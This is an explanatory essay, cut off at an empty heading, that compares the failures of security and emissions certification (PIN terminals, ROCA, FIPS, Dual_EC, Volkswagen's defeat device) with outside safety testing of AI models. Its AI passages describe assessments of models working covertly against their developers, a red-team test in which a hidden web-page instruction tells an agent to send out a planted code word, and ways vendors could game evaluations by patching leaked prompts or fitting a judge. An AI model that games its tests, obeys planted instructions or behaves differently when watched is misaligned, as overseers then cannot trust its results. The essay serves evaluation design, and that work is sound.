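In late 2007, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University found that they could tap two widely used PIN entry devices, the terminals on which shoppers type their card PINs. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes the attack on one of them, the Ingenico i3300. A criminal cuts a small hole in the case and hooks a paperclip onto a line that carries PINs and card details unencrypted. A rear compartment in the terminal has room for the tapping device. The criminal can then make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card and use it with the PIN in cash machines that don't read chips. Criminals were already using similar attacks on this terminal.

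The scope included tapping attacks, since the protection profile specifically required a terminal to detect tapping devices with high probability or to respond automatically so that they did no harm. A licensed laboratory passed the i3300 anyway. The researchers asked for the laboratory's name and its report but received neither, though both should be public for a Common Criteria evaluation.

No certification body had ever seen the report. The UK banks' trade association, APACS, ran its own approval scheme and described the terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated", which is not the same as certified. GCHQ told the researchers that it knew nothing about the devices and referred them to APACS and the manufacturers. It added that anyone can use Common Criteria for a private evaluation because the standard is published, but that the result has no official standing. Visa, which had also approved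 the terminals, refused to withdraw its certification.

The laboratory was therefore at fault, and APACS had left out the review that might have caught the mistake. Anderson adds that the profile was impossible to meet. If so, the laboratory should have failed every terminal it received, a difficult result to give paying customers. Outsiders had neither the laboratory's name nor its report, so they could not tell whether it had been lenient or had missed the attack.

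The ROCA flaw is a different kind of failure because it affected properly certified chips. Matus Nemec and colleagues, mainly at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, published it in October 2017. It was in software that the German company Infineon supplied with its security chips, which were used in identity cards, laptops and login tokens. The software generated keys for RSA, a method of encryption and digital signature whose safety depends on keeping two large prime numbers secret. To find primes quickly, it tried only numbers of the form

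p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is the product of the first few dozen primes or more, depending on the key length. No number of this form is divisible by any of those small primes, so the chip wastes less time on candidates that are obviously not prime. But M is almost as large as p, which leaves little room for k and a to vary. For a 256-bit prime, k has 37 bits and a has 62. An attacker therefore faces at most 99 bits of uncertainty, compared with nearly 250 for a randomly chosen prime of that length.

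Nemec and colleagues combined this structure with a known factoring technique and could recover the primes from the public key alone. They estimated that factoring a 1,024-bit key would take at most 97 days on one processor core, and a 2,048-bit key about 141 years. An attacker can divide the work among thousands of rented processors, so even a 2,048-bit key offers little protection. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards.

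According to Infineon, the German certification body had certified the key-generation function as part of a software library, and nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. The function was therefore in scope, and there is no sign that the laboratory skipped a required step. The flaw was missed because Common Criteria does not cover the inherent quality of cryptographic algorithms. The researchers found it by looking for patterns in the keys that the chips produced. A government laboratory using the standard method would probably have missed it too.

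### Do laboratories race to the bottom?

Murdoch and colleagues argue that a vendor will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes faster. Strict laboratories then lose business, which gives laboratories a reason to relax their standards. The scheme's designers foresaw this conflict of interest, so they gave the final decision to a certification body and required laboratories to hold a licence, which the authorities can withdraw for poor work.

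Critics had reported some of this behaviour. In Route Fifty's *Under attack*, also from 2007, the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro said that vendors were negotiating with evaluators and "walking down the street to a second evaluator" if they didn't get what they wanted. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said that some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because they were easier than American ones. Mutual recognition adds to the temptation, because a certificate from the most lenient country is valid in the others. Murdoch and colleagues had also heard strict laboratories complain about lost business. All of this is testimony, some of it from people with an interest in the matter, and none of these people measured how often it happened. Better evidence on testers paid by the firms they test comes from experiments with auditors in other industries.

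Paller also said that the laboratories were testing "the paperwork" and not the product. He exaggerated, since even EAL1 calls for functional testing. But of the 186 validated products Route Fifty listed, 181 were at EAL4 or below, where evaluators relied heavily on the vendor's documents and did little work on the code.

Davidson answered in GCN that national schemes, not laboratories, have the final say, and that a laboratory doing substandard work would come under scrutiny. She said vendors generally chose laboratories on expertise and cost. Oracle used mainly British and German laboratories because they knew its software well. This is a sensible reason, since a laboratory that has seen several versions of a database may find flaws that a newcomer would miss, but the laboratory may also come to depend on the next contract. Davidson was speaking as a laboratory customer, and Oracle had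 used its evaluations to advertise its products as "Unbreakable" until several people found ways to breach their security.

GCHQ pointed out that British laboratories also had to hold a general accreditation for testing laboratories and undergo regular audits. It added that a single certification body dealt with all the laboratories and took a direct part in each evaluation, so it could compare the laboratories' work.

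As of 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and they thought the threat of withdrawal was too weak to keep standards up. GCHQ had argued earlier that the lack of withdrawals could show that gentler methods worked and that withdrawal was a last resort. The lack of withdrawals can't settle the question, because it could result from either good supervision or no real supervision.

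Other figures would be more informative, such as how often certification bodies sent reports back or how often a second laboratory reached the same result on the same product. Shapiro complained that outsiders couldn't repeat an evaluation because vendors kept the source code and much of the evidence private. The PIN terminals are the nearest thing to a test case. A licensed laboratory passed a device that a paperclip could defeat, and the authorities treated this as outside their responsibility because nobody had asked them for a certificate. Supervision may have worked well for official certificates, but it did not stop a laboratory from using its licensed status to win work that no certification body would review.

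Making laboratories more dependent on a government also has risks. Anderson describes a trial of encryption software for Britain's National Health Service, in which GCHQ wanted a product that would let the authorities recover keys. A £3,000 Danish product without this feature worked, while a £100,000 British product with it produced nothing usable. A company with a GCHQ-approved laboratory then evaluated the trial and reported the opposite. Anderson does not know whether GCHQ told the company what to write or the staff guessed what it wanted.

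### Shared protection profiles

A profile needs a competent and neutral author as much as a product needs a competent tester. Anderson describes how France wanted approval for an electronic tachograph, which records truck drivers' hours, over British and German opposition. The French wrote a relaxed profile and sent it to a British laboratory that knew nothing about smartcards and didn't know that its government objected. Once the laboratory had approved the profile, Britain had to either accept it or undermine confidence in Common Criteria, and it chose to accept.

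From about 2010, NIAP, which runs the US scheme, dealt with vendor-written scope by moving to shared protection profiles. It now accepts a product only if it follows a NIAP-approved profile, and the vendor cannot drop mandatory requirements or add its own. The profiles also specify the tests the laboratory must run for each requirement. Technical communities of vendors, laboratories, government agencies and users help to write them, and international communities do the same for profiles that several countries share. Under the Recognition Arrangement as revised in 2014, countries automatically recognise evaluations against these international profiles, but recognise other evaluations only up to assurance level EAL2.

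Vendors therefore have much less room to leave out the weak part of a product. Microsoft has since had Windows evaluated against NIAP's operating-system profile, which covers encrypted network connections and how the system checks software updates. Products that pass against the same version of a profile have met the same core requirements, so buyers can compare them. Vendors also gain less by choosing a lenient laboratory, because the laboratory has less discretion over what to test.

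But the vendor still hires the laboratory and can read the tests before finishing the product. Seeing the tests early matters less for a requirement such as rejecting unsigned updates, which a product either meets or doesn't, than for a list of jailbreak prompts, which a vendor can block one by one without fixing the underlying weakness. Vendors also help write the profiles. Their knowledge is useful, but they benefit from requirements their current products already meet.

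The US gave up some depth for this consistency. NIAP's profiles generally require a basic search for vulnerabilities, focused on publicly known flaws, whereas European smartcard evaluations use skilled attackers with laboratory equipment. The US also gave up some coverage, because a product without a suitable profile cannot get a US certificate.

In a 2021 survey by Sun and colleagues, 46% of about 60 respondents from organisations that make IT products agreed that the lack of an approved profile made certification difficult. One said there was no profile for software-defined wide-area networks, which governments were already using. Another said Common Criteria had no method for products that deliver some of their security from the cloud. Most of the survey's participants worked in Australia, and the researchers recruited many through Common Criteria conferences and user groups, so the percentage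 may not hold for vendors in general. The two examples are more informative because they show that the profiles lagged behind products customers already had.

The EU has kept more of the original flexibility. Its voluntary scheme, EUCC, has applied since 27 February 2025 and replaces member states' national Common Criteria schemes. It uses the same documents, so vendors still write the security target and hire the laboratory. Its two levels, "substantial" and "high", reflect how strong an attacker the laboratory simulates. For the most demanding attack tests, a product must normally belong to a recognised technical field, such as smartcards, or follow a listed profile.

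EUCC requires more than the old scheme did after certification. The vendor must monitor its product for vulnerabilities and deal with them, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. This partly solves the problem of the patched Windows PC. But private certification bodies, supervised by national authorities, can now issue certificates at the "substantial" level. Davidson's defence relied on a national scheme having the final say, and at this level a vendor can choose the certifier as well as the laboratory. At the "high" level, a national authority issues the certificate itself or authorises another body to do so.

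### Scope in OpenAI's outside assessments

AI developers and their outside testers have no equivalent of a certification body or a shared protection profile, so the scope depends largely on what the two sides agree. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether a malicious user could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to become dangerous. METR called the scope of its review "intentionally narrow". OpenAI supplied guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and the danger thresholds came from OpenAI's own safety framework. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had not asked it to decide whether those thresholds were the right ones.

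In September 2026, OpenAI published broader plans that set out four areas for outside assessment and seven principles for the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports two definitions that the rest of the document depends on. A safety claim is a specific, testable statement about a model's safety, and should give the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing an activity's risks adequately, and must state the remaining risk.

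A safety claim sets the scope of an assessment much as a security target does, and the developer writes it. Suppose OpenAI claimed only that its safeguards would stop an untrained user for an hour. An assessor could confirm that claim, but it would not cover the attack on GPT-5.5 that UK AISI developed in six hours.

OpenAI's document, however, gives assessors more freedom than a Common Criteria laboratory has. OpenAI invites them to challenge its assumptions and look for risks it has missed. One of the four areas is the safety cases for training, evaluation, internal use and release. OpenAI expects several assessors to divide this work by expertise. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception or getting around restrictions.

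Assessors would also test whether the safeguards around a model withstand jailbreaks and stop the model from giving dangerous help with biology or hacking. They would have "grey box" access, meaning some knowledge of how the system works inside. OpenAI wants tests under realistic operating conditions, including tests of how agents interact with access controls and isolated environments. A Windows evaluation on a disconnected workstation would not have met that requirement.

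The principles leave the conclusions to the assessors, but developers get time to fix problems before publication and can ask for redactions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that, on the day OpenAI published the document, it had not named a partner or set terms of access. According to the same article, EU law already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing under standardised protocols. Such protocols could become something like a shared profile, although the law assigns testing to the developer.

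The first agreements followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo will examine four claims about models working covertly against their developers: that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will also publish a list of the questions it couldn't assess, so readers can see gaps in the scope more easily than they could in a Windows certificate.

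METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities and change its methods as it learns more, so it can pursue problems that OpenAI did not anticipate. However, it can only pursue problems that appear in that run and that it can find with the agreed access.

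## How FIPS validation separates writing the test from running it

FIPS 140, the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, gives a vendor less control over its own test than Common Criteria does, which lets the vendor write the document that sets the test's scope. A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, signs it or generates keys, and it can be a chip, a whole device or a software library. Public bodies adopt the FIPS 140 requirements, and a government server generates the test items for the algorithms inside a module.

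NIST and what is now the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security set up two validation programmes in 1995. Algorithm validation tests whether an implementation of a standard method, such as the AES cipher, gives the right answers. Module validation covers everything around the algorithm, including how the module stores keys, recognises its users and resists tampering. Vendors have a strong reason to take part because US federal agencies must treat data protected by unvalidated cryptography as if it were unencrypted, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025).

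### How the algorithm test works

Suppose a company has written its own version of a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint. The test follows the steps in NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*:

1. A laboratory tells NIST's server what the implementation supports, such as the message lengths it accepts.
2. The server generates inputs to match.
3. The laboratory or the vendor runs the inputs through the implementation and sends back the outputs.
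4. The server checks the outputs and returns a verdict.
5. If the implementation passes and an accredited laboratory ran the test on the production server, NIST can add it to a public list, with the vendor's name, the operating environment and the details of the algorithm.

A vendor can't pass by memorising earlier answers, because there are too many possible inputs. AES with its shortest key takes a 128-bit key and a 128-bit block of data, so there are 2^256, or about 10^77, possible inputs. A vendor that had stored a trillion answers would have about one chance in 10^65 of holding the answer to the next random input. The only practical way to pass is to compute AES correctly, which is what the customer wants.

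If an implementation fails on only one input in four billion, 10,000 random inputs will almost certainly not reveal the mistake. NIST therefore tries to generate test cases that are likely to expose errors.

The server also can't verify which program produced the answers, because NIST never receives the implementation. A dishonest vendor could run the inputs through someone else's correct code and submit those outputs. Fresh inputs don't prevent this, so the programme has to rely on whoever runs the test to use the implementation being validated.

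For that reason NIST has two servers. According to NIST's *Accessing the ACVTS*, anyone can request free credentials to practise on the demonstration server. Only accredited laboratories can use the production server, and they must first complete a validation of each algorithm on the demonstration server. The laboratory may belong to the vendor. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-162-2025* (2025) defines a "first-party" laboratory as part of the company that makes the product, or under common control with it, and requires it to be organisationally independent. A vendor's own staff can therefore run the test, but they don't write the items or mark the answers.

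### Module validation

No server can mark a whole module, so people do more of the work:

| Job | Algorithm validation | Module validation |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the scope | Vendor declares what the implementation supports | Vendor draws the boundary of the module |
| Writes the tests | NIST's server | International standards committee, with changes by NIST and its Canadian partner |
| Runs them | Accredited laboratory, sometimes the vendor's own | Accredited laboratory that the vendor chooses |
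| Judges the result | NIST's server | Laboratory, then government reviewers |
| Publishes | NIST | NIST |

The standard has 11 areas of requirements and four security levels. For each requirement, it lists what the vendor must document and what the tester must do. The laboratory reads the documents and source code, tests the module and reports to the government reviewers. If the laboratory finds a fault, it can work with the vendor to fix it before reporting.

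Laboratories found many faults in the early years. In Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002), the programme's director said that 80 of 164 modules had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management, and that 88 of 332 algorithm implementations also had flaws. By 2011, according to NIST's *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, laboratories had found and corrected security flaws in 61% of the modules that vendors submitted.

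These figures are good evidence that outside testing improves products, because vendors had presumably thought their modules were ready. NIST went further, saying that without the programme the federal government would have had less than a 50% chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. That claim assumes that agencies would have bought the same modules and that nobody else would have found the flaws. The figures also can't show how many flaws the laboratories missed.

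After NIST has issued a certificate, a competitor, an academic or a possible buyer can challenge it by sending the programme a signed request that identifies the requirement the module fails. The programme forwards the request to the laboratory that did the original testing, so the laboratory assesses its own work first. The programme then reviews the laboratory's answer and makes the final decision.

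### USB drives that opened without the password

In December 2009, the German security firm SySS reported that it could read encrypted USB drives from SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston without knowing the password. The drives used AES with a 256-bit key, which nobody had broken. A program on the user's computer checked the password and, if it was right, sent the drive a string of characters that unlocked it. The string was the same for every password. SySS wrote a small tool that altered the program in the computer's memory so that it always sent the string.

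At least three of the affected USB drive models had FIPS 140-2 certificates, according to Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010). NIST's initial analysis was that the fault lay in the password software that authorised decryption, which was outside the certified module. The vendor draws the module's boundary. When Route Fifty reported the case, NIST had not revoked the certificates but was considering whether to change the certification process. Kingston recalled its drives, while SanDisk and Verbatim issued software updates.

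NIST's answer is only partly convincing, because the drive itself released the data to any computer that sent a fixed string. Schneier (2010), in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, blamed how people read certificates. He wrote that a Level 2 certificate means only that the product uses certain good algorithms and has some resistance to tampering, but marketing departments encourage customers to take it as proof of security. Picod (2017), in *Attacking Encrypted USB Keys The Hard(ware) Way*, still found many weaknesses that certification did not cover. But he thought certification was important, partly because it makes manufacturers disclose some of their cryptographic design, which helps others audit it.

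Preparing a product for the test can also introduce a fault. Testers had to be able to check the output of the random number generator in OpenSSL, a widely used open-source cryptography library, so the developers added code that made the generator predictable during testing. Duchovni (2007) pointed out in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module* that the tests exercised only this predictable mode. They could easily miss that the generator customers used was not taking in fresh randomness properly.

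### When the standard itself is suspect

Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006, raises a different problem: an implementation could follow the standard perfectly and still be unsafe. The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. Users of such curves can multiply a point by a number, but nobody has a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. Writing x(A) for the horizontal coordinate of a point A, each round computes

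r = x(sP)

output = x(rQ), without its top 16 bits

next s = x(rP)

An ordinary attacker who sees the output can't find r, so the next s stays secret. But there is a number e such that eQ = P, and in 2007 Shumow and Ferguson showed in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual* that an attacker who knows e can find the next s. The attacker tries all 65,536 values of the missing 16 bits, which gives a short list of candidates for the point rQ, and multiplies each candidate by e. For the right candidate, the result is e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP, and the horizontal coordinate of rP is the next s. The following output shows which candidate was right, and from then on the attacker can predict every number the generator produces.

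The standard did not explain how Q was chosen. Whoever chose the points could have picked them so as to know e, and nobody else could check. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) notes that the generator was also slower than the alternatives and its output less random. It also says that the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 pointed to Dual_EC as part of a systematic effort by the NSA.

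FIPS validation made the problem harder to avoid. The standard let users generate their own points, which would have shut out anyone who knew e for the official ones. But according to Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014), an implementation needed the official points to get FIPS certification. A vendor that generated its own points to make its product safer would therefore have failed, even though products with the possible back door passed. When NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC in 2013, CERT/CC, a US centre that publishes security warnings, suggested generating new curves as one remedy but noted that this was incompatible with FIPS.

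Vendors did not have to include Dual_EC, which was one of four permitted generators. OpenSSL included it because a sponsor asked. Its project manager explained that a validation took about a year on average and that OpenSSL had to wait years between validations, so the project put as much as possible into each one. OpenSSL's version of Dual_EC turned out to have a bug that caused errors when anyone tried to use it.

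When someone other than the vendor writes the test, the vendor can't shape it, but the test's author may have interests of its own. No number of fresh inputs from NIST's server would have exposed the weakness in Dual_EC, because the server would have checked the answers against the same suspect standard. Outside researchers who could read the standard found the weakness.

### Delays and automation

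In recent years, validating a module has taken up to two years, while vendors update software every few weeks or months. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) attributes the delay to a shortage of staff, incomplete submissions and unclear documentation. The delay harms security because agencies that must buy validated products have fewer to choose from. A vendor also loses its validation if it changes the module without at least a shorter revalidation.

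NIST responded by checking less before issuing a certificate. Until October 2024, it offered an interim validation after staff had reviewed a submission for completeness. The interim certificate lasted two years, compared with five for a full one, and carried a note so that buyers would know the difference.

Automation is the longer-term answer. NIST has worked with laboratories and with vendors including Apple, Amazon and Cisco on a system in which laboratories submit evidence in machine-readable form. Its server lists the evidence each kind of module needs. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the server could also catch inconsistencies and tell the laboratory at once. NIST began putting these tools into the production system in 2026. They reduce the paperwork, but a human reviewer still has to check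 that a submission makes sense, for example that it doesn't present a network switch as a software module.

### What carries over to red teaming

AI red-team testing could divide the work in much the same way. The developer would declare what its model can do, and an outside body would generate new attacks suited to those capabilities. An accredited laboratory would run the attacks, and the outside body would score the replies. Practice and graded tests would run on separate servers. This would stop the developer from training on the exact prompts, but a pass would mean much less than it does for AES.

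Every bit of an AES output is either right or wrong, but a judge has to decide whether an AI model's reply is harmful. Whether an answer about chemistry gives dangerous help depends on what the reader already knows, and experts can disagree. A vendor can also train its model to phrase harmful answers in ways the judge tends to pass.

The other reason is that attackers are not limited to the test's generator. A program that gives the right answer to every input NIST's server could send is a correct AES program, but a chatbot that refuses every prompt from a generator may still answer the same request when it is written in a style the generator never produces. Testing more prompts from the same generator gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate on its prompts, but the result still doesn't extend to other attacks.

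Some red-team tests have results that can be checked exactly. A tester can put a random code word in an AI agent's files, hide an instruction on a web page telling the agent to send the word to an outside address, and see whether it arrives. Software can create a new word, page and address for every run. But the hidden instruction still has to be written, and its wording matters because an agent that resists many clumsy instructions may obey a clever one.

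The separation can also be impractical. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, points out that some elicitation methods need repeated adjustment to a particular model. The person who writes such a test needs about as much access as the person who runs it, so splitting the jobs makes little sense.

### Held-out prompts in AILuminate

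MLCommons can't generate unlimited good prompts, so AILuminate relies on its 12,000 held-out prompts. The held-out and practice sets came from one random draw, so they should differ in difficulty only by chance. This makes overfitting easier to measure than it would be if the two sets of attacks came from different sources.

If a product that has never seen either set gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts, the difference between its two rates will have a standard error of

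√(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 12,000)

or about 0.13 percentage points. A product that does better on the practice set by more than about a quarter of a point has probably been fitted to the practice prompts. If the writers reused ideas, a careful tester would want a larger difference.

The drawback of the random draw is that both sets share the contractors' writing habits. A vendor that trains on the practice set can learn those habits and improve equally on the secret set, so comparing the two will show no gap. To detect this, MLCommons would need prompts from writers who had nothing to do with the original stock.

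### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a benchmark of about 300 unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, so it needs no judge. There was still trouble over who paid for the problems and who could see them. The research organisation Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when no earlier model had scored more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

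OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known of OpenAI's role. Epoch's contract had restricted what it could disclose, and Epoch conceded that it should have negotiated harder for openness. It then set aside about 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions.

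Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but this was a different version of the model, probably with less computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. An agreement not to train on the problems doesn't prevent a company from using them and their solutions to decide which version of a model to develop further.

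Fifty held-out problems are also too few to detect a modest advantage from having seen the solutions. If a model scores around 25% on both the 250 problems whose solutions its developer has seen and the 50 whose solutions it hasn't, the difference has a standard error of about 6.7 points, so Epoch could confidently detect an advantage only if it were 13 points or more. The developer could also pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, so withholding the questions as well as the solutions would have been safer.

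Outsiders would find the same arrangement just as hard to trust in a safety test. A vendor can pay for new test items without owning or seeing them, and the evaluator should disclose the payment before anyone reports a score.

### How held-out items leak and when to retire them

Held-out items can leak without being stolen, and the vendor's own interface is only one route. If the scorer is another company's model, that company may receive both the prompts and the replies. Contractors remember the items they wrote, and evaluators tend to publish a few striking examples in their reports.

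Scores also leak information about the secret items. A vendor can change its product, keep the change if the score improves, and try again. After enough rounds, the product fits those items even though the vendor has never read them.

The rule of three can be extended to show how quickly this happens. Suppose a vendor has had k earlier runs on the same n items, and each run could return one of B different results. However the vendor reacts to those results, it can arrive at no more than B^k different versions of its product for the next run. A version that fails against a share p of attacks gets through all n items with a probability of at most e^(−pn). The chance that any of the possible versions with a failure rate of p or more gets through undeservedly is therefore at most B^k × e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate of a product that passes with no failures:

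p = (3 + k ln B) / n

With no earlier runs this is the ordinary 3/n. For a suite of 1,000 items, the bound grows as follows:

| What the vendor learns from each run | Possible results (B) | Bound after 10 earlier runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1.0% |
| One of five grades | 5 | 1.9% |
| The number of failures | 1,001 | 7.2% |
| Which items failed | 2^1000 | None (70% after just one) |

These are worst cases, which assume that the vendor extracts as much as it can from each result. In the last row, however, the vendor needs no special skill, because it can patch the failures on the list. An evaluator who wants to reuse a suite should therefore report a grade and withhold the list of failures. The vendor still needs details to fix dangerous weaknesses, which the evaluator can provide by disclosing and retiring a few items, or by describing the weakness and letting the vendor find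 its own examples. NIST avoids this choice because its server can produce a new set of inputs for the next run.

An evaluator should retire an item as soon as it appears in public or reaches a vendor that has not agreed to delete it. The evaluator should also fix the number of runs of the whole suite in advance and keep a reserve of items, from the same random draw, that no product has faced. If a product fails on 1% of 1,000 old items and 4% of 500 reserve items, the difference is three percentage points with a standard error of about 0.9. The old items then no longer measure that product fairly, and the evaluator should replace them. The reserve items are no longer fresh either, because the product has now faced them.

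A suite's attacks can also become outdated without leaking, which has probably happened if even poorly defended products pass. Retired items still make good practice material. Running the old and new suites on the same few models at the changeover lets readers compare scores from before and after.

### Who should write the new items

Thurnherr and colleagues set out four ways to develop an evaluation: a government institute writes it alone, a government institute writes it with contractors, a government institute or an AI company funds an outside group to write it, or the AI company writes it itself. They suggest first identifying who can do the work, which depends on expertise, access to the model, money and, for some weapons risks, security clearance. They then suggest asking which of these candidates would be quickest and which is independent enough for the size of the risk.

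They apply this to three examples:

| What the test is for | Who should develop it |
|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, tested with deep access to the model | Government institutes |
| Help with biological weapons from unclassified information, tested by measuring how much better people do with the model | Several outside groups with public funding, and possibly AI companies |
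| Misuse for hacking, tested by attacking the model from outside | Several outside groups with public funding, and possibly AI companies |

For the last two, the memo suggests that governments could require AI companies to develop some of the tests, provided others can verify them. A company's conflict of interest matters less if a public body can tell when a test doesn't work. Cryptographic tests are easy to verify because anyone with a correct implementation can check the expected answers. A red-team suite is harder to verify because a low attack success rate can mean either a safe product or weak attacks. One way to check a suite is to run it on a model with known weaknesses. If it misses them, a good score on another product is little evidence of safety. If it finds most of them, the result is less conclusive, particularly if the vendor knew which weaknesses the check would use.

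The memo's criteria aren't meant as a formula, and they can conflict. The company that built a model may be the quickest to write a test for an urgent new risk, but it also has the most to gain from an easy one. A government could let the company write the first version, pay an outside group to replace it, and mark the company's score as provisional until the replacement is ready.

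## How vehicles were built to recognise the emissions test

European regulators tested new cars with the same published driving cycle from 1990 until 2017, whereas NIST's server generates new inputs each time a laboratory tests a cipher. In the European test, called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a car ran on rollers in a laboratory for 20 minutes, simulating an 11-kilometre trip at an average of 34 km/h. Carmakers knew the required speed at every second, and Volkswagen used that knowledge to build cars that could detect when they were being tested.

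### European type approval before 2015

A carmaker needs type approval, a certificate covering a whole model, before it can sell that model in the EU. A national authority grants the approval, and a testing firm it has accredited, called a "technical service", carries out or witnesses the tests. Approval in one EU country is valid in all the others. According to the High Court of Justice's *Crossley & Ors v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft & Ors* (2020), a judgment in a case brought by about 91,000 owners and lessees, a manufacturer could apply to any national authority. Most chose the one in their home country, and Volkswagen applied to Germany's.

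Carmakers could choose the technical service too. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) reports the findings of a European Parliament inquiry that most testing took place in the carmakers' own laboratories, and that they could run the test on a new model many times before inviting the technical service to the final run. Fees were a significant source of income for the authorities and the technical services, and both did only the minimum checks that the law required. A strict authority therefore risked losing work to another authority, much as a strict Common Criteria laboratory risked losing work to another laboratory.

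### Legal optimisation and illegal switching

Carmakers could lower a car's test results without special software. Some ran in the test car, adjusted its brakes, carefully chose its tyres and tyre pressure, or disconnected the alternator to reduce the load on the engine. The rules left room for these "flexibilities", which mainly reduced measured fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions.

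New cars emitted about 7% more CO2 on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 40% more in 2016. Over that period, official emissions fell by almost 31%, while emissions on the road fell by only 9%. Most of the apparent reduction therefore came from fitting cars to the test, or from technology that worked better in the test than on the road.

A defeat device is different because it changes how the car behaves once the test is over. Muncrief, German and Schultz (2016), in *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations*, found that American and European law defined it in nearly identical words. It is any part of the design that senses something, such as temperature or speed, and uses it to make the emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet. The law allows exceptions for protecting the engine from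 damage, for starting it, and for conditions that the test substantially covers. A car may therefore sense the temperature and adjust its engine, unless doing so weakens the emission controls in ordinary driving without one of these reasons.

Volkswagen's EA 189 diesel engine reduced nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are harmful to breathe, by sending some of the exhaust gas back into the cylinders. More recirculation meant less NOx but more soot. The engine's software could run this system in two modes, and the High Court judgment describes how it chose between them:

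1. The software started in Mode 2, which recirculated less exhaust gas and favoured fuel economy and a smoother, quieter drive.
2. Before the engine started, the software checked whether the oil and the surrounding air were at roughly 18 to 32°C, whether the fuel and coolant were within similar ranges, and whether the air pressure matched an altitude below about 1,000 metres. If so, it switched to Mode 1, which recirculated more gas and produced less NOx.
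3. During the drive, it checked how far the driver pressed the accelerator. In some models, it also compared the distance covered over time with a narrow corridor that included the NEDC.
4. If the drive left these limits, the software returned to Mode 2 and stayed there until the driver restarted the engine under the right conditions.

The larger, 3.0-litre engines in American cars used a timer that matched the length of the US test. In American cars with smaller engines, the software also used the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers.

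Volkswagen told the court that its engineers had struggled to meet the European NOx limit in time. In Europe, it had also argued that exhaust recirculation was not part of the emission control system, so software that adjusted it could not be a defeat device. Muncrief and colleagues point out that recirculation was the main way cars of that generation controlled NOx. The judge ruled that the software was a defeat device and called it the "obvious truth" that the software was there to get the cars through type approval.

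### The road tests that exposed Volkswagen

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the research organisation where Muncrief and colleagues worked, commissioned West Virginia University to test diesel cars on American roads in 2013. The ICCT expected them to be cleaner than European ones because the US limit was about 43 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, compared with 180 in Europe.

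The university's engineers tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They put a portable emissions measurement system in each car, connected it to the exhaust pipe with a tube, and drove on motorways, city streets and mountain roads around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, about 4,000 kilometres.

The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit, or roughly 650 to 1,500 mg/km, and the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The BMW stayed at or below the limit on most routes and exceeded it mainly in the hills. Both Volkswagens then passed the official test at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory.

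These results ruled out the simplest explanations. Faulty portable equipment or impossibly demanding routes should have made the BMW fail badly too, and the two Volkswagens should have failed in the laboratory if they were broken.

The university published the results in May 2014, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled the cars that December to update their software. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found only a small improvement, so they changed the laboratory test. They ran one part of the official cycle repeatedly, and NOx emissions rose as the test went on, which none of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for.

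The regulators then made clear that they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device in September 2015 and later acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had similar software, including more than 8 million in Europe.

### Why American regulators got an answer

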